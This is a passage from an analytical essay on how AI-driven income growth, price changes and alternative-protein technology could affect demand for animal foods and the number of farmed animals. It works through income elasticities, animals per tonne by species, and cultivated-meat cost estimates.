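In the middle scenario, world population grows by 16% and average income by 76%. Demand for animal foods rises by 80%, from 1,259 million tonnes in 2021 to 2,266 million in 2050. If income elasticities stayed at their 2021 values, demand would reach 2,538 million tonnes. Over half of the growth is in Asia and Oceania, and more than a quarter is in Africa. Milk makes up a large part of the tonnage, so the number of animals wouldn't necessarily rise by 80%.

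The projection is too low because it applies the 2050 elasticity to all the income growth since 2021, although the paper assumes the elasticity falls gradually over those years. For Europe, the paper projects about 300 million tonnes in 2050. Using the average of the starting and final elasticities would give about 330 million.

A bigger problem, which has the opposite effect, is that nearly half of the income elasticities in the collection measure how purchases respond to a household's total food budget, not to its income. These estimates are higher, by 0.25 on average, because people spend only part of any extra income on food. The regional predictions assume the same mix of methods as the collection, so they are probably about 0.12 too high for this purpose.

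The OECD's outlook projects much less growth, with meat consumption per person rising by only about 2% by 2035, even though meat gets cheaper. At its recent pace, average income would grow by about 17% over ten years, which would imply an income elasticity between 0.1 and 0.2. Part of the difference arises because population is growing fastest in countries where people eat little meat, which holds down the world average even if everyone eats more. But the difference is too large to explain that way alone, which is a reason to be wary of forecasts that rely on income elasticities near 1.

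### What happens when incomes double, or grow tenfold

If average income in Europe doubled and the income elasticity stayed at 0.69, Europeans would buy 61% more animal food (2^0.69 = 1.61). That would be about 1.4 kg per person per day, up from just under 0.9 kg. If incomes rose tenfold, the same elasticity would give 4.2 kg a day. People can't eat that much, so the elasticity must fall long before incomes rise that far.

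The IFPRI income elasticities for animal foods fall over time, to 0.38 in Europe by 2050. Europe's falls mostly because its population gets older, and older people's diets respond less to income. A country's average income has almost no effect on the elasticity in the paper's main model. If AI made Europeans much richer within ten years, the elasticity would therefore fall less than it does by 2050 in the projections, because the population would have had only ten years to age.

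A separate model in the same paper looks only at animal products, and there the elasticity does fall as countries get richer, by about 0.13 each time income doubles. With a starting elasticity ε and incomes multiplied by g, consumption then grows by a factor of

exp(ε · ln g − ½ · b · (ln g)²)

where b is 0.188, the model's estimate of how quickly the elasticity falls. For Europe, this gives 54% more animal food when income doubles and three times as much when it rises tenfold. Three times as much is still 2.6 kg a day, so the elasticity must fall faster than this model suggests.

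Data on individual households show income elasticities falling much more steeply as incomes rise. *How Does Income Heterogeneity Affect Future Perspectives on Food Consumption?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses diaries from 2007 to 2009, in which 22,210 urban households in six Chinese provinces recorded their food purchases for over a year. Across thirteen foods, the income elasticities ranged from 0.57 to 1.02 for the poorest fifth of households, with beef the highest, and from 0.16 to 0.24 for the richest fifth.

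Zhu and colleagues then simulated fifteen years of growth, during which incomes rose roughly two and a half times. They ran the simulation once with a single set of elasticities for everybody and once with a hundred income groups, so that a household's elasticities changed as it got richer:

| Food | Growth per person, one group | Growth per person, 100 groups |
|---|---|---|
| Pork | 57% | 30% |
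| Beef | 67% | 32% |
| Poultry | 53% | 24% |
| Eggs | 38% | 22% |
| Seafood | 52% | 19% |

Using one elasticity for everyone roughly doubles the projected growth. AI could raise incomes by more than two and a half times, which would make the error larger.

### Better meat instead of more meat

Richer people spend more on meat, but much of the extra money buys better meat. *Meat taxes in Europe can be designed to avoid overburdening low-income consumers* (Klenert, Funke and Cai, 2023) used household surveys from 25 European countries, mostly from 2010. Per person, the top fifth of households by total spending spent 81% more on meat than the bottom fifth, but bought only 29% more by weight. They paid about 40% more per kilogram, for products such as fillets and organic meat.

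In the same paper, Klenert and colleagues calculate that a 5% meat tax would cost people in the bottom fifth about €25 a year, or 0.24% of their total spending, and those in the top fifth about €49, or 0.11%. This implies that the top fifth spends roughly four times as much overall. Since they buy only 29% more meat by weight, the elasticity is only about 0.18 by weight, compared with 0.41 for the money spent on meat.

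That is far below the IFPRI figure of 0.69 for Europe. The two aren't strictly comparable, since one covers meat and the other covers all animal foods. Rich and poor households also differ in other ways, such as age and education. But many income elasticities come from studies of how households divide their budgets, and in those a switch to more expensive meat can look like a switch to more meat. The three assumptions lead to very different diets:

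| Assumption for Europe | Income doubles | Income rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity stays at 0.69 | +61% (1.4 kg a day) | × 4.9 (4.2 kg a day) |
| Elasticity starts at 0.69 and falls by 0.13 with each doubling | +54% (1.3 kg a day) | × 3.0 (2.6 kg a day) |
| Elasticity is 0.18, as between rich and poor Europeans | +13% (1.0 kg a day) | × 1.5 (1.3 kg a day) |

Only the last row looks believable for a tenfold rise, and even that may be too high.

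Buying better meat can still change the number of farmed animals. In the US, chicken with an organic or "natural" label rose from 3.7% of chicken sold in shops in 2009 to 19.4% in 2018, according to Luke and colleagues. The "natural" label only restricts ingredients and processing, so it doesn't change how many chickens farmers need. But if richer shoppers chose slower-growing breeds, each kilogram of meat would take more animal-years. Farmers must also raise more birds per kilogram eaten if people want only breast meat, unless they can sell the legs abroad, as American companies do.

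Satiation puts a looser limit on how much meat people buy than on how much they eat. Someone who can't eat any more may still throw more away or feed better meat to a dog.

### Has meat eating peaked?

If people ate less meat once they became rich enough, AI-driven growth would eventually reduce the number of farmed animals even without meat substitutes. Parlasca and Qaim cite an estimate that meat consumption levels off or falls when incomes exceed about 36,000 international dollars a year. That estimate and the levelling-off in Europe and North America seem to support this possibility.

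However, the household data don't support the idea that high income itself makes people eat less meat. The richest Europeans eat 29% more meat than the poorest. In urban China, the income elasticities of the richest fifth were small but still positive. That group ate less of most foods by the end of the simulation by Zhu and colleagues, but its positive elasticities can't have caused the decline. Assumed price changes and households moving up from poorer groups are more likely causes.

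Comparisons between countries mix the effect of income with the effects of everything else that changes as countries develop. Rich countries usually have older populations, more health advice and more people who object to factory farming. AI could raise incomes without speeding up those other changes, so it is safer to expect consumption of animal products to level off as people get richer than to expect it to fall.

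### Who gets AI's income

The effect of AI on demand therefore depends on whose income grows. If AI does most of the work people now do, much of the income that goes to workers today could go to the owners of computers, robots and land. This shift might not happen right away. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models a race between automation and investment in which wages can keep rising as long as some work still needs people, but collapse once machines can do all of it.

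Suppose AI brings a European shareholder an extra $1 million a year, on top of an income of $100,000. If she eats an average amount of animal food for Europe, an income elasticity of 0.18 implies that she would buy about 170 kg more a year. That estimate is probably too high, since she could already afford whatever she wanted to eat.

Suppose the same $1 million goes to 1,000 people with the average African income, which was about $4,100 in 2021 in the IFPRI data (in international dollars, adjusted for local prices). Each gets $1,000, which raises their income by about a quarter. At an elasticity of 1.35, each buys about 34% more animal food, or 23 kg on top of 66 kg. Together they buy about 23 tonnes more, well over a hundred times as much as the shareholder.

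The same contrast appears between regions. An extra $1 trillion a year would add about 22 million tonnes of demand in Africa and 10 million in Asia and Oceania. In Europe it would add 8 million tonnes at the IFPRI elasticity, or 2 million if the elasticity is 0.18.

The ways of sharing AI's gains that would reduce poverty the most would probably also add the most farmed animals. If a rich country taxed its AI companies and paid the money to its own citizens, the effect on demand would be fairly small, because most of them already eat as much meat as they want. A dividend for everyone in the world would raise demand much more.

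Past data can't settle how much inequality matters. Roche and colleagues tested whether a country's inequality affects its elasticities and found no statistically significant effect. They also cite a review by Cirera and Masset that concluded inequality within countries is unlikely to change total food demand much. But AI could make incomes far more unequal than in any of the countries studied.

Differences between countries matter more in the IFPRI projections. The paper runs its calculation on several standard scenarios that climate researchers use. None of them is about AI, but one has very unequal growth and another has fast growth that reaches poor countries:

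| Scenario | Average world income | Average income in Africa | Demand for animal foods | Per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $14,300 | $4,100 | 1,259 million tonnes | 160 kg |
| 2050, unequal growth | $22,100 | $5,100 | 2,149 million tonnes | 235 kg |
| 2050, middle scenario | $25,100 | $8,100 | 2,266 million tonnes | 247 kg |
| 2050, fast growth | $38,500 | $15,300 | 2,817 million tonnes | 329 kg |

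In the fast-growth scenario, the average person worldwide would buy more animal food than the average European did in 2021. Demand would grow by 71% even in the unequal scenario, because incomes in Asia would still rise a great deal. A world in which nearly all the gains went to a few owners would be quite different from any of these scenarios.

### Cheaper goods and lost wages

Poor people can gain from AI through lower prices, even if they own no shares in AI companies and their wages never rise. If clothes, phones and transport get cheaper, they have more money left for food, and if meat gets cheaper, they can buy more of it. With a price elasticity of −0.93, halving the price of animal foods would lead Africans to buy 91% more. With the −0.34 from the supermarket experiment, they would buy 27% more. A large increase is more believable in Africa than in Europe because most Africans are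 far from eating as much of these foods as they want.

The effects of cheaper food and higher incomes overlap, so a forecast can easily count the same gain twice. Cheaper food raises people's real incomes, and the usual price elasticity already includes the resulting change in how much they buy. A forecaster who separately adds growth in real incomes should therefore use a compensated elasticity, which excludes that change. For animal foods worldwide, Roche and colleagues put the compensated elasticity at −0.61 and the usual one at −0.72. The difference is larger for people who spend much of their income on food.

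AI could also make some poor people poorer. A country that relies on clothing factories or call centres could lose that work to machines abroad. At an income elasticity of 1.35, a family whose real income halved would buy about 60% less animal food. If that happened to hundreds of millions of people while the gains went to a small number of owners, AI could lower the demand for meat, unless meat became cheap enough to make up for the lost wages.

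## Why the mix of species matters

To turn kilograms of food into numbers of animals, we need to know which foods people buy. An extra tonne of milk takes about two months of one cow's life, while an extra tonne of peeled shrimp takes about 100,000 shrimp.

### Animals per tonne

| Food | Edible kg per animal | Life in days | Animals killed per tonne | Animal-years per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
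| Milk | 33,000 | 1,825 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Beef | 227 | 395 | 4.4 | 4.8 (11 with the breeding herd) |
| Pork | 66 | 183 | 15 | 7.6 |
| Chicken | 2.03 | 47 | 490 | 63 |
| Eggs | 16 | 501 | 63 | 87 |
| Salmon | 1.95 | 639 | 510 | 900 |
| Shrimp | 0.01 | 190 | 100,000 | 52,000 |
| Insect meal | 0.00007 | 28 | 15 million | 1.2 million |

Most of the lifespans and edible shares come from Reducing Suffering's *How much direct suffering is caused by various animal foods*, which relies mainly on American data from around 2017. The weights for beef and pork come from USDA's *Livestock Slaughter 2025 Summary* (2026), and the weight for chicken comes from its *Poultry Slaughter 2025 Summary* (2026). The milk figure assumes three years of milking at today's American yield.

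The last two rows are rougher estimates. They assume a 20 g shrimp that is half edible and the black soldier fly larvae described earlier. The lifespans are Rethink Priorities' estimates of the number alive divided by its estimates of the number killed or raised each year.

The calculation for chicken goes like this:

- The average broiler weighed 6.62 pounds alive, or 3.0 kg. About 67.5% of that is edible, which is 2.03 kg.
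- A tonne therefore takes 1,000/2.03 = 493 birds.
- Each lives for 47 days, so a tonne takes 493 × 47/365 = 63 animal-years.

And for beef:

- The average carcass weighed 872 pounds, or 396 kg. About 57.5% of that is boneless beef, which is 227 kg.
- A tonne therefore takes 1,000/227 = 4.4 cattle.
- At 395 days each, that is 4.4 × 395/365 = 4.8 animal-years.

The beef figure is a large undercount because it leaves out the steer's mother, and a cow has only about one calf a year. By comparison, a sow produces nearly 30 pigs a year, and the hens that lay eggs for the broiler industry add only about 4% to the number of chickens alive. Dividing the whole herd by its output avoids this problem. USDA counted 86.2 million cattle in January 2026 and 94.2 million in July, for an average of 90.2 million. About 9.6 million of those were dairy cows, and The Cattle Range's *All Cattle & Calves Down Slightly*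 (2026) lists another 3.9 million heifers that farmers were keeping to replace them. Subtracting both groups leaves 76.7 million animals for 6.8 million tonnes of boneless beef, or 11 animal-years per tonne.

Eggs do worse on animal-years than on deaths. Producing a tonne of eggs kills about an eighth as many birds as producing a tonne of chicken but takes more bird-years. Counting the male chicks that hatcheries kill would roughly double the deaths but barely change the bird-years. Faunalytics' *Animal Product Impact Scales 2026* (Bryant, 2026) includes those chicks, along with animals that die before slaughter and food lost on the way to the plate. It also ranks eggs higher on animal-days than on lives. Shellfish rank so high on both measures that Faunalytics left them off its main charts to keep the other bars readable.

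The table's comparison by weight unfairly favors milk, which is mostly water. But a tonne of hard cheese still takes only about 1.5 cow-years, assuming 10 kg of milk per kilogram of cheese.

### Moving 1% of beef to chicken

Suppose Americans replaced 1% of their beef with the same weight of boneless chicken. That would be 68,000 tonnes, assuming they eat about as much beef as the country produces.

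| | Cattle | Chickens | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slaughtered per year | −0.30 million | +33.5 million | +33.2 million |
| Alive at one time | −0.77 million | +4.32 million | +3.55 million |

That is 112 more chickens killed for each animal spared. Our World in Data's *What are the trade-offs between animal welfare and the environmental impact* (2024) puts the figure at about 200, assuming a smaller chicken and comparing bone-in carcass weights.

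The effect on the number of animals alive at any time is smaller, because cattle live longer and need a breeding herd, but it goes in the same direction. *Replacing chicken meat with beef or pork is better than the reverse* (2024), a forum post, explains in its comments that the number of animals needed to supply a given amount of meat is inversely proportional to the edible meat each produces per year. Each broiler adds only about 43 g of edible meat per day of life, even though it grows very fast for its size, while the beef herd, mothers included, produces about 240 g per animal per day.

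Price changes would reduce the effect somewhat. Under Norwood and Lusk's estimates from earlier, cattle production would fall by 68% of the lost demand, and chicken production would rise by 76% of the new demand. The net increase would be about 25 million animals killed and 2.8 million alive.

Climate policy often encourages replacing beef with chicken, since a chicken burger has a carbon footprint around 80% smaller than a beef burger's, according to Our World in Data. Bryant warns that universities and governments that consider only carbon when buying food can affect many more animals.

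### Does chicken replace beef at all?

The sociologist Richard York doubts that people make this swap on any scale. *Troublesome Trends in Meat Consumption* summarises his 2021 study of many countries between 1961 and 2013. Poultry consumption per person rose fivefold worldwide over that period, and consumption of fish and other seafood doubled. York found that the growth in poultry had no noticeable effect on how much of other meats people ate, and that the growth in seafood had no effect on consumption of meat from land animals, so both added to the total.

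He calls this a displacement paradox and has found it elsewhere. For example, petroleum could replace whale oil, but it also powered ships that made whales easier to catch, and whaling expanded.

Newer figures are similar. Sentient Media reports that average chicken consumption rose from 2.9 kg per person a year in 1961 to 17.0 kg in 2022, and pork consumption rose from 8.0 kg to 13.9 kg, while consumption of every other meat stayed roughly flat.

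American data seem to contradict York. FoodPrint's *Switching from beef to chicken isn't the sustainability flex you think* (2024) describes a long-running switch from beef to chicken. That is only a trend, but several demand studies described earlier found that people bought less beef when poultry got cheaper. The IFPRI elasticities also imply some substitution, because demand for chicken alone responds more to price than demand for animal foods as a group.

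Both findings can be right because they measure different things. Demand studies estimate how much beef people would buy if chicken got cheaper and nothing else changed, whereas York looked at how much beef people bought as chicken consumption grew in countries where many other things were also changing.

Suppose incomes rise by 50% and the income elasticity of beef is 0.5. The higher incomes alone would raise beef sales by 22%. Suppose the price of chicken also halves, and the elasticity of beef demand with respect to the price of chicken is 0.2. The cheaper chicken then cuts beef sales by 13%. People end up eating about 7% more beef and much more chicken. Chicken has replaced some of the beef they would otherwise have eaten, but the totals don't show this because consumption of both rose.

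Adjusting for income in a statistical model should reveal some of the missing 13%. But other factors, such as refrigerators, supermarkets and cheap feed, also raise consumption of several kinds of meat at once. York and Gossard (2004), in *Cross-national meat and fish consumption*, compared 132 countries and found that natural conditions and economic development both affected how much meat and fish people ate. *Drivers of Animal Source Food Consumption* (2022) relates consumption within each country to income and the year. Its year variable combines the effect of prices with that of everything else that changed over time, so this kind of model can't isolate the effect of cheaper chicken.

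York's explanation is a price feedback. In the University of Oregon's *Study: Pushing chicken and fish doesn't cut into beef*, he compares meat with petrol, which gets cheaper if enough people drive less, so others drive more. The s/(s+e) factor describes the same feedback, which could be strong for beef because it needs a lot of land. With a supply elasticity of 0.3 and a demand elasticity of 0.7, beef production would fall by only 30% of the initial drop in demand.

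Whether extra chicken replaces beef matters a great deal for the climate but much less for the number of farmed animals. Even if every extra kilogram of chicken replaced a kilogram of beef, the cattle spared would offset only 18% of the extra chickens alive and 1% of those killed.

AI might lower the price of beef as well as chicken, through cheaper feed and robotic butchering. Chicken might then gain only a small price advantage and take few sales from beef.

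### Which animals AI would cheapen most

Today's sensors are most profitable on dairy cows, and higher milk sales would add few animals. If lower prices raised American milk sales by 10%, farmers would need about a million more cows. The same percentage rise in chicken sales would require about 120 million more birds alive at any one time.

More capable AI would probably favour farming small animals over large ones. A broiler barn holds tens of thousands of birds of the same age and breed, so one robot design can work in thousands of barns. Slaughterhouses are just as standardised. National Chicken Council's *Broiler Chicken Business Key Facts 2025* lists 155 plants, averaging about 62 million birds each per year. The industry directly employs 367,515 people. Assuming each worker costs a company $50,000 a year, labour adds about 38 cents to every pound of ready-to-cook chicken, so robots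 could save companies a lot of money.

Cattle are less uniform. In 2025 the average steer carcass weighed 955 pounds and the average cow carcass weighed 658 pounds. Most beef cows live outdoors. Beef herds take years to expand, while a chicken company can fill a new barn within weeks.

Small animals also turn feed into meat efficiently. According to the National Chicken Council, American broilers needed 4.7 pounds of feed to gain a pound of weight in 1925 and 1.92 pounds in 2009. If transformative AI left land as the main cost, foods that need little cropland would become relatively cheap. Grain-fed beef would become relatively expensive, more so than beef from cattle that graze land with few other uses.

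Breeders and engineers have already made most of the easy gains in chicken farming, though, which weakens the case for chicken. The feed figure was already 2.0 in 1985, and the share of birds that die early has hardly changed since 1970. Fish, shrimp and insect farming are younger industries with higher losses, so AI could plausibly cut their costs by a larger percentage. I guess that these products will get cheaper fastest, followed by chicken and pork, with beef last, which is close to the worst order for reducing the number of farmed animals.

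### Animals that become feed

The table leaves out the animals that many farmed animals eat. Bryant, replying to a comment on *Animal Product Impact Scales 2026* (JLRiedi, 2026), said that 92% of the wild-caught fish used as feed goes to fish and shrimp farms, about 5% to pigs and 3% to poultry. The shares for pigs and poultry used to be much larger. In 2002, according to Reducing Suffering, pigs ate 24% of the world's fishmeal and fish oil, and poultry ate 22%.

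Suppose a salmon farm uses a kilogram of wild fish, weighing 20 g each, for every kilogram of live salmon. Since about half of a salmon is edible, a tonne of salmon meat would take 100,000 wild fish as well as 510 salmon. Faunalytics counts each of these wild fish as one death but only one day of suffering, because they lived in the wild until capture. A count of farmed animals leaves them out, and anyone who cares about deaths could reasonably object to that.

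Buying fewer fish for feed doesn't necessarily reduce the number caught. In a comment on *Updates to Faunalytics' Animal Product Impact Scales*, Michael St. Jules points out that when a stock is overfished, catching a smaller share of it lets the population recover, which may increase the catch in the long run.

AI might instead help companies replace fishmeal with insects. A tonne of fishmeal takes roughly 4.5 tonnes of fish, or about 225,000 fish at 20 g each. A tonne of insect meal takes 15 million larvae, all of them farmed. Even if insect meal made up only a small share of chicken feed, the larvae would outnumber the chickens. A tonne of chicken meat comes from about 490 chickens, which eat about 2.8 tonnes of feed at 1.9 kg per kilogram of live weight. If 5% of that feed were insect meal, it would take about 2 million larvae. Meal made from microbes or plants would not require farming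 insects, so the number of farmed animals depends heavily on which substitute for fishmeal AI makes cheapest.

### More animals from less meat

In 2025, American slaughterhouses produced 0.5% less meat than in 2024 (about 240,000 tonnes) but killed 1% more animals (about 100 million), based on the sum of USDA's totals for livestock and poultry. Beef production fell by 4%, while chicken production rose by 2%.

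If someone gives up a kilogram of beef and eats 200 g more chicken, they eat 800 g less meat, but farmers have to keep slightly more animals at any one time. Only about 9 g of extra chicken is enough to cancel the reduction in animal deaths from giving up the beef.

The number of farmed animals can also fall while meat production rises. Replacing a tonne of chicken with five tonnes of beef would slightly reduce the number of animals alive and spare about 470 lives, though it would be much worse for the climate. Bryant reports that Americans have shifted somewhat towards eating larger fish, such as salmon and pangasius, which helped lower the estimated number of lives per kilogram. A tonne of shrimp requires as many animal-years as 58 tonnes of salmon or about 820 tonnes of chicken.

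A forecast in tonnes can be a very poor guide to the number of animals. IFPRI projects that demand for animal foods will grow by about a billion tonnes by 2050, much of it milk. If one tonne in every thousand of that growth were peeled farmed shrimp, farms would kill about 100 billion more shrimp a year, which is more than all the land animals that slaughterhouses now kill in a year.

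## Whether AI can make alternative proteins cheap

Producing a tonne of peeled shrimp takes about 100,000 shrimp, while growing a tonne of shrimp cells in a tank would take almost none. If AI made foods like that cheaper than meat and fish, it could reduce the number of farmed animals even as people got richer. Cultivated meat still costs far more than ordinary chicken, and there is little sign that AI has lowered its price much.

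### How companies grow meat

Companies start with a small sample of cells from an animal. Most animal cells stop dividing after a while, so companies have to find or engineer a cell line, a population of cells that keeps dividing reliably. They usually want cells that grow while floating in liquid, because that makes it easier to move to bigger tanks.

The liquid, called the growth medium, is water with sugar, amino acids, salts, vitamins and growth factors, which are proteins that signal cells to divide. Researchers used to add serum from the blood of unborn calves. At least six companies have approval for products grown without serum, according to Moulange and McAuliffe's Rethink Priorities report, *AI and Cultivated Meat* (2026).

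The cells multiply in a series of progressively larger bioreactors, tanks that keep them warm, stirred and supplied with oxygen. A centrifuge then separates the cells from the liquid, leaving a paste suitable for nuggets and burgers. For a steak or a chicken breast, the cells also need a scaffold, an edible structure they attach to while they mature into muscle and fat. The main cost estimates cover only the paste, so a steak would cost more than those estimates.

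A chicken's blood carries oxygen to its cells, its liver and kidneys clear away waste, and its immune system fights bacteria. Cells grown in a tank need machinery for much of this work, and they have no immune system to protect them. Many bacteria double in less than an hour, while animal cells take about a day, so a few stray bacteria can overrun a batch. Operators therefore have to sterilise the tank, the pipes and everything that goes in.

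Waste limits how many cells a tank can hold. Humbird (2021), in *Scale‐up economics for cultured meat*, calculated that ordinary cells in a 20,000-litre tank would stop growing at about 7 grams per litre, because the ammonia they release poisons them. Cells with a more efficient metabolism could reach 110 grams per litre, and AI might help engineers design them. In larger tanks, though, carbon dioxide becomes the limit. A more efficient metabolism doesn't remove this limit, because cells still release about as much carbon dioxide as they take in oxygen. In Humbird's model, tanks of about 50,000 litres give the lowest cost.

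### What it costs

Humbird priced a plant with 24 tanks of 20,000 litres each, which would make 6,800 tonnes of cells a year in an industry making 100,000 tonnes. The plant would cost $328 million to build, and the cells would cost $37 a kilogram even with the more efficient metabolism.

| Cost | Dollars per kg of cells |
|---|---|
| Amino acids and sugar | 19 |
| Building, maintaining and insuring the plant | 12 |
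| Growth factors | 3 |
| Filters and other consumables | 1 |
| Energy and other utilities | 1 |
| Labour | 1 |

Labour is about 3% of the total cost at Humbird's plant, much as on the Dutch chicken farm. The two differ most in the cost of buildings and equipment. Dutch farmers spent about 12 euro cents on housing per kilogram of edible chicken, roughly a hundredth of what Humbird's plant costs per kilogram.

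Amino acids are expensive largely because companies make pure ones in small quantities. In Humbird's data, the price falls by about a third each time production doubles. He estimated that replacing most of the amino acids with soybean meal broken down by enzymes could lower the cost of a kilogram of cells to $22. If the cultured meat industry instead grew to 100 million tonnes a year, more than a quarter of today's world meat output, nutrients would cost almost nothing, but a kilogram of cells would still cost about $16.

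The Good Food Institute (GFI), a nonprofit that promotes alternative proteins, doesn't accept that this limits the whole field. Its *Preliminary review of technical assumptions within the Humbird analysis* calls the study thorough but points out that stirred tanks are not the only way to grow cells.

Other estimates vary widely. CE Delft's *TEA of cultivated meat* (2021), from a Dutch consultancy, lowered its estimate from $149 a kilogram to $5.66 by changing its assumptions about cell density, cell size, run time and the price of growth factors. *Entomoculture*, a cost study of growing insect cells for food, notes that CE Delft used proprietary data, so others cannot reproduce the result. Garrison and colleagues (2022) estimated about $63 a kilogram, which The Unjournal's *Workshop* describes as optimistic.

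Pasitka and colleagues (2024) had better evidence because they grew chicken cells continuously, but they used a 1.8-litre vessel, and the cost depends heavily on how far the method scales. *Cultivated meat*, a cost model that one person published online in June 2026, takes three figures from their study: $22 a kilogram with 20,000-litre tanks, $24 with 5,000-litre tanks and $39 with many 500-litre ones. *Meating the moment* quotes a lower figure from the same study, $6.20 a pound (about $13.70 a kilogram), but that is for a mixture of cells and plant protein. Believer Meats, the company that funded the research, built a plant for 12,000 tonnes a year but went bankrupt in December 2025, allegedly still owing its builders $34 million, according to Moulange and McAuliffe.

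Companies now claim much cheaper media. Pasitka's cost $0.63 a litre. Meatly, a British pet food company, reports 22 pence, and Clever Carnivore, an American company, reports 7 cents. But a price per litre means little unless we know how much meat a litre makes. A kilogram of cells takes about nine litres at 110 grams per litre and eighteen at 55 grams.

A medium with few nutrients also can't support a dense culture, because cells can't contain more protein than the amino acids they receive, as *Environmental Impacts of Cultured Meat* points out. Its assumptions imply that cells are about 21% protein, so 110 grams of cells need at least 23 grams of amino acids. These would cost about 5 cents even at $2 a kilogram, the price Humbird hopes for from soybean meal. A 7-cent medium could support such a culture only if all its other ingredients together cost about 2 cents or less.

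In one of the newest and boldest industry claims, reported in FoodNavigator's *Will cultivated meat soon compete on price?* (2026), a partner at the consultancy Arthur D. Little calls a cost below €10 a kilogram for cultivated meat "scheduled" and treats that as rough parity with meat. That is about the price of lamb, at €9.91, and not far above beef, at €7.60, but chicken cost €2.92 and pork €1.50. Parity with beef would do little to reduce the number of farmed animals, because replacing a tonne of beef spares about four cattle, while replacing a tonne of chicken spares nearly 500 birds.

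*Cultivated meat* reaches a similar result for the US. It estimates that the cells could cost no less than about $7.50 a kilogram, of which $6 is for the production plant. With another $5 for processing and retail, cultivated meat would cost as much as beef steak, but two and a half times as much as ground chicken.

Cultivated meat has still made real progress. In *Cultivated Meat Has Been Declared Dead. I Remain Optimistic* (Friedrich, 2026), GFI's founder Bruce Friedrich recalls a 2016 tasting at which two people got half a nugget each, and guesses that it cost $15,000. The company that held it, now called UPSIDE Foods, began selling chicken at eight Californian restaurants in November 2026. *Cultivated chicken moves closer to mass production* (Fox, 2026) reports that the company's tanks hold more than 20,000 litres, the size Humbird assumed, and that it can match the price of premium organic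 chicken. The product also contains soy protein, pea fibre and olive oil, which lower the cost. The company's plant can make about 450 tonnes a year, enough to replace the meat of about 220,000 of the 9.4 billion chickens raised in the US each year.

### Plants and microbes

Plant-based meat is made from much cheaper ingredients. Humbird gives a price of $0.33 a kilogram for soybean meal that is 48% protein. At that price, 14 cents would buy 200 grams of protein, about as much as a kilogram of raw chicken contains.

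Shoppers pay far more than that suggests. By industry estimates from the early 2020s, plant-based meat in American shops cost roughly twice as much as beef, and the gap with chicken was wider. Most of the difference must come from purifying, shaping and flavouring the protein, and from small factories and marketing. AI could reduce some of these costs, but so far companies have mainly used it to look for better recipes. NotCo and Climax Foods both say their software searches huge numbers of plant ingredient combinations for the ones that best imitate animal products. Open Philanthropy found it hard to tell how much this had improved the products rather than the companies' pitches to investors.

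A model that predicts taste needs many recipes paired with tasters' ratings. The organisation NECTAR is collecting this data for plant-based foods, but hardly any exists for cultivated meat. Such a model could also lower costs by finding cheap ingredients that people like as much as expensive ones.

Fermentation falls between plant-based foods and cultivated animal cells in cost. Some companies, such as Quorn, grow a fungus and sell the whole fungus as food, at prices roughly in line with British beef mince. Others engineer microbes to make a single protein, such as whey or egg white. These proteins are still expensive, and companies make them in small volumes. Microbes grow much faster than animal cells, and their rigid cell walls let them survive harder stirring.

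Humbird fitted a line to the prices of proteins that engineered microbes already make:

price in dollars per kg = 79,000 × (tonnes produced per year)^(−0.861)

On this line, a protein costs about $200 a kilogram at 1,000 tonnes a year and about $4 at 100,000 tonnes, which would compete with milk protein. The line probably exaggerates the benefit of volume, because it runs from medicines to industrial enzymes, which differ in purity as well as quantity. But it suggests that fermented proteins could become cheap without any breakthrough in AI, if enough people bought them.

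### What AI is doing so far

Moulange and McAuliffe looked for signs that AI is lowering the cost of cultivated meat. They read research papers, industry reports and cost studies, attended a conference, and interviewed five people from companies, universities and nonprofits. Specialists then checked a draft. They looked about five years ahead and assumed that transformative AI wouldn't arrive in that time. This is how they judged each obstacle:

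| Obstacle | Progress without AI | Is AI helping already? | Could it within five years? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing cells and media | Some | Partially | Yes |
| Making the science work in large tanks | Some | Partially | Yes |
| Matching the taste and texture of meat | Some | No | Yes |
| Producing at a profit | Some | Partially | Partially |
| Cost of plants and equipment | Some | No | Unclear, probably not |
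| Slow approval | None | Partially | Partially |
| Political bans | None | No | Probably not |
| Consumer attitudes | None | No | Unclear |
| Funding | None | No | Unclear, probably not |

The clearest use of AI is in designing growth media. A medium has dozens of ingredients, and nobody can test every combination. A company tests some recipes and trains a model on how well the cells grew. The model then predicts how well cells would grow in untested recipes and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. Researchers test the most promising or informative recipes, add the results to the training data, and repeat. Multus, which makes media, does this with thousands of automated experiments.

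Hoxton Farms, which makes cultivated fat, built a model called BrightQuant that estimates cell density from ordinary images, so workers don't have to stain the cells. Gourmey, a French company, worked with the AI company DeepLife on a digital twin of bird cells, a simulation for trying out changes before testing them in the laboratory. Magic Valley, in Australia, works with Pythag Tech on cell culture media and on controlling its tanks. Pythag Tech raised $4.25 million for this kind of work in October 2026, according to Protein Production Technology's *Pythag Tech raises US$4.25 million to tackle cultivated meat’s production costs*.

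Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much money any of this saved. Clever Carnivore credits AI with part of the fall in its media costs but gives few details. Moulange and McAuliffe found no cultivated meat company reporting that it used AlphaFold, an AI that predicts protein structures, although designing better growth factors is an obvious use for it. *Feeding the Future*, a recent review of food technology, describes this use of AI as at an early demonstration stage.

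The best-documented savings came from engineers who stopped copying the pharmaceutical industry. Vow, an Australian company, hired former SpaceX engineers and built a 20,000-litre tank for under $1 million. Meatly tested a 320-litre tank that cost £12,500. Similar tanks can cost £250,000.

Moulange and McAuliffe blame the slow uptake of AI on scarce data, secrecy and a lack of money and staff. Finding out how cells behave in large tanks is expensive, and companies keep the results to themselves, so each new company probably repeats the others' mistakes. Investment in cultivated meat fell from about $1 billion in 2021 to $74 million in 2025, while about half of the world's venture capital went to AI companies. Some companies may be using AI much more than they admit, which makes it less certain that uptake is slow.

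They expect data to remain the main constraint even as AI improves. That seems right for models that can only analyse the data people give them. A transformative AI that ran its own robotic laboratories could produce the missing data, and then the main limit would be how fast it could run experiments.

Another problem is that AI seems to be most useful where costs are already falling. *Cultivated meat* finds that cheaper growth media alone won't make cultivated meat as cheap as ordinary meat, because large tanks and the rest of the factory cost too much. AI probably won't help with factories and equipment soon (see the table above).

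### Work that takes physical time

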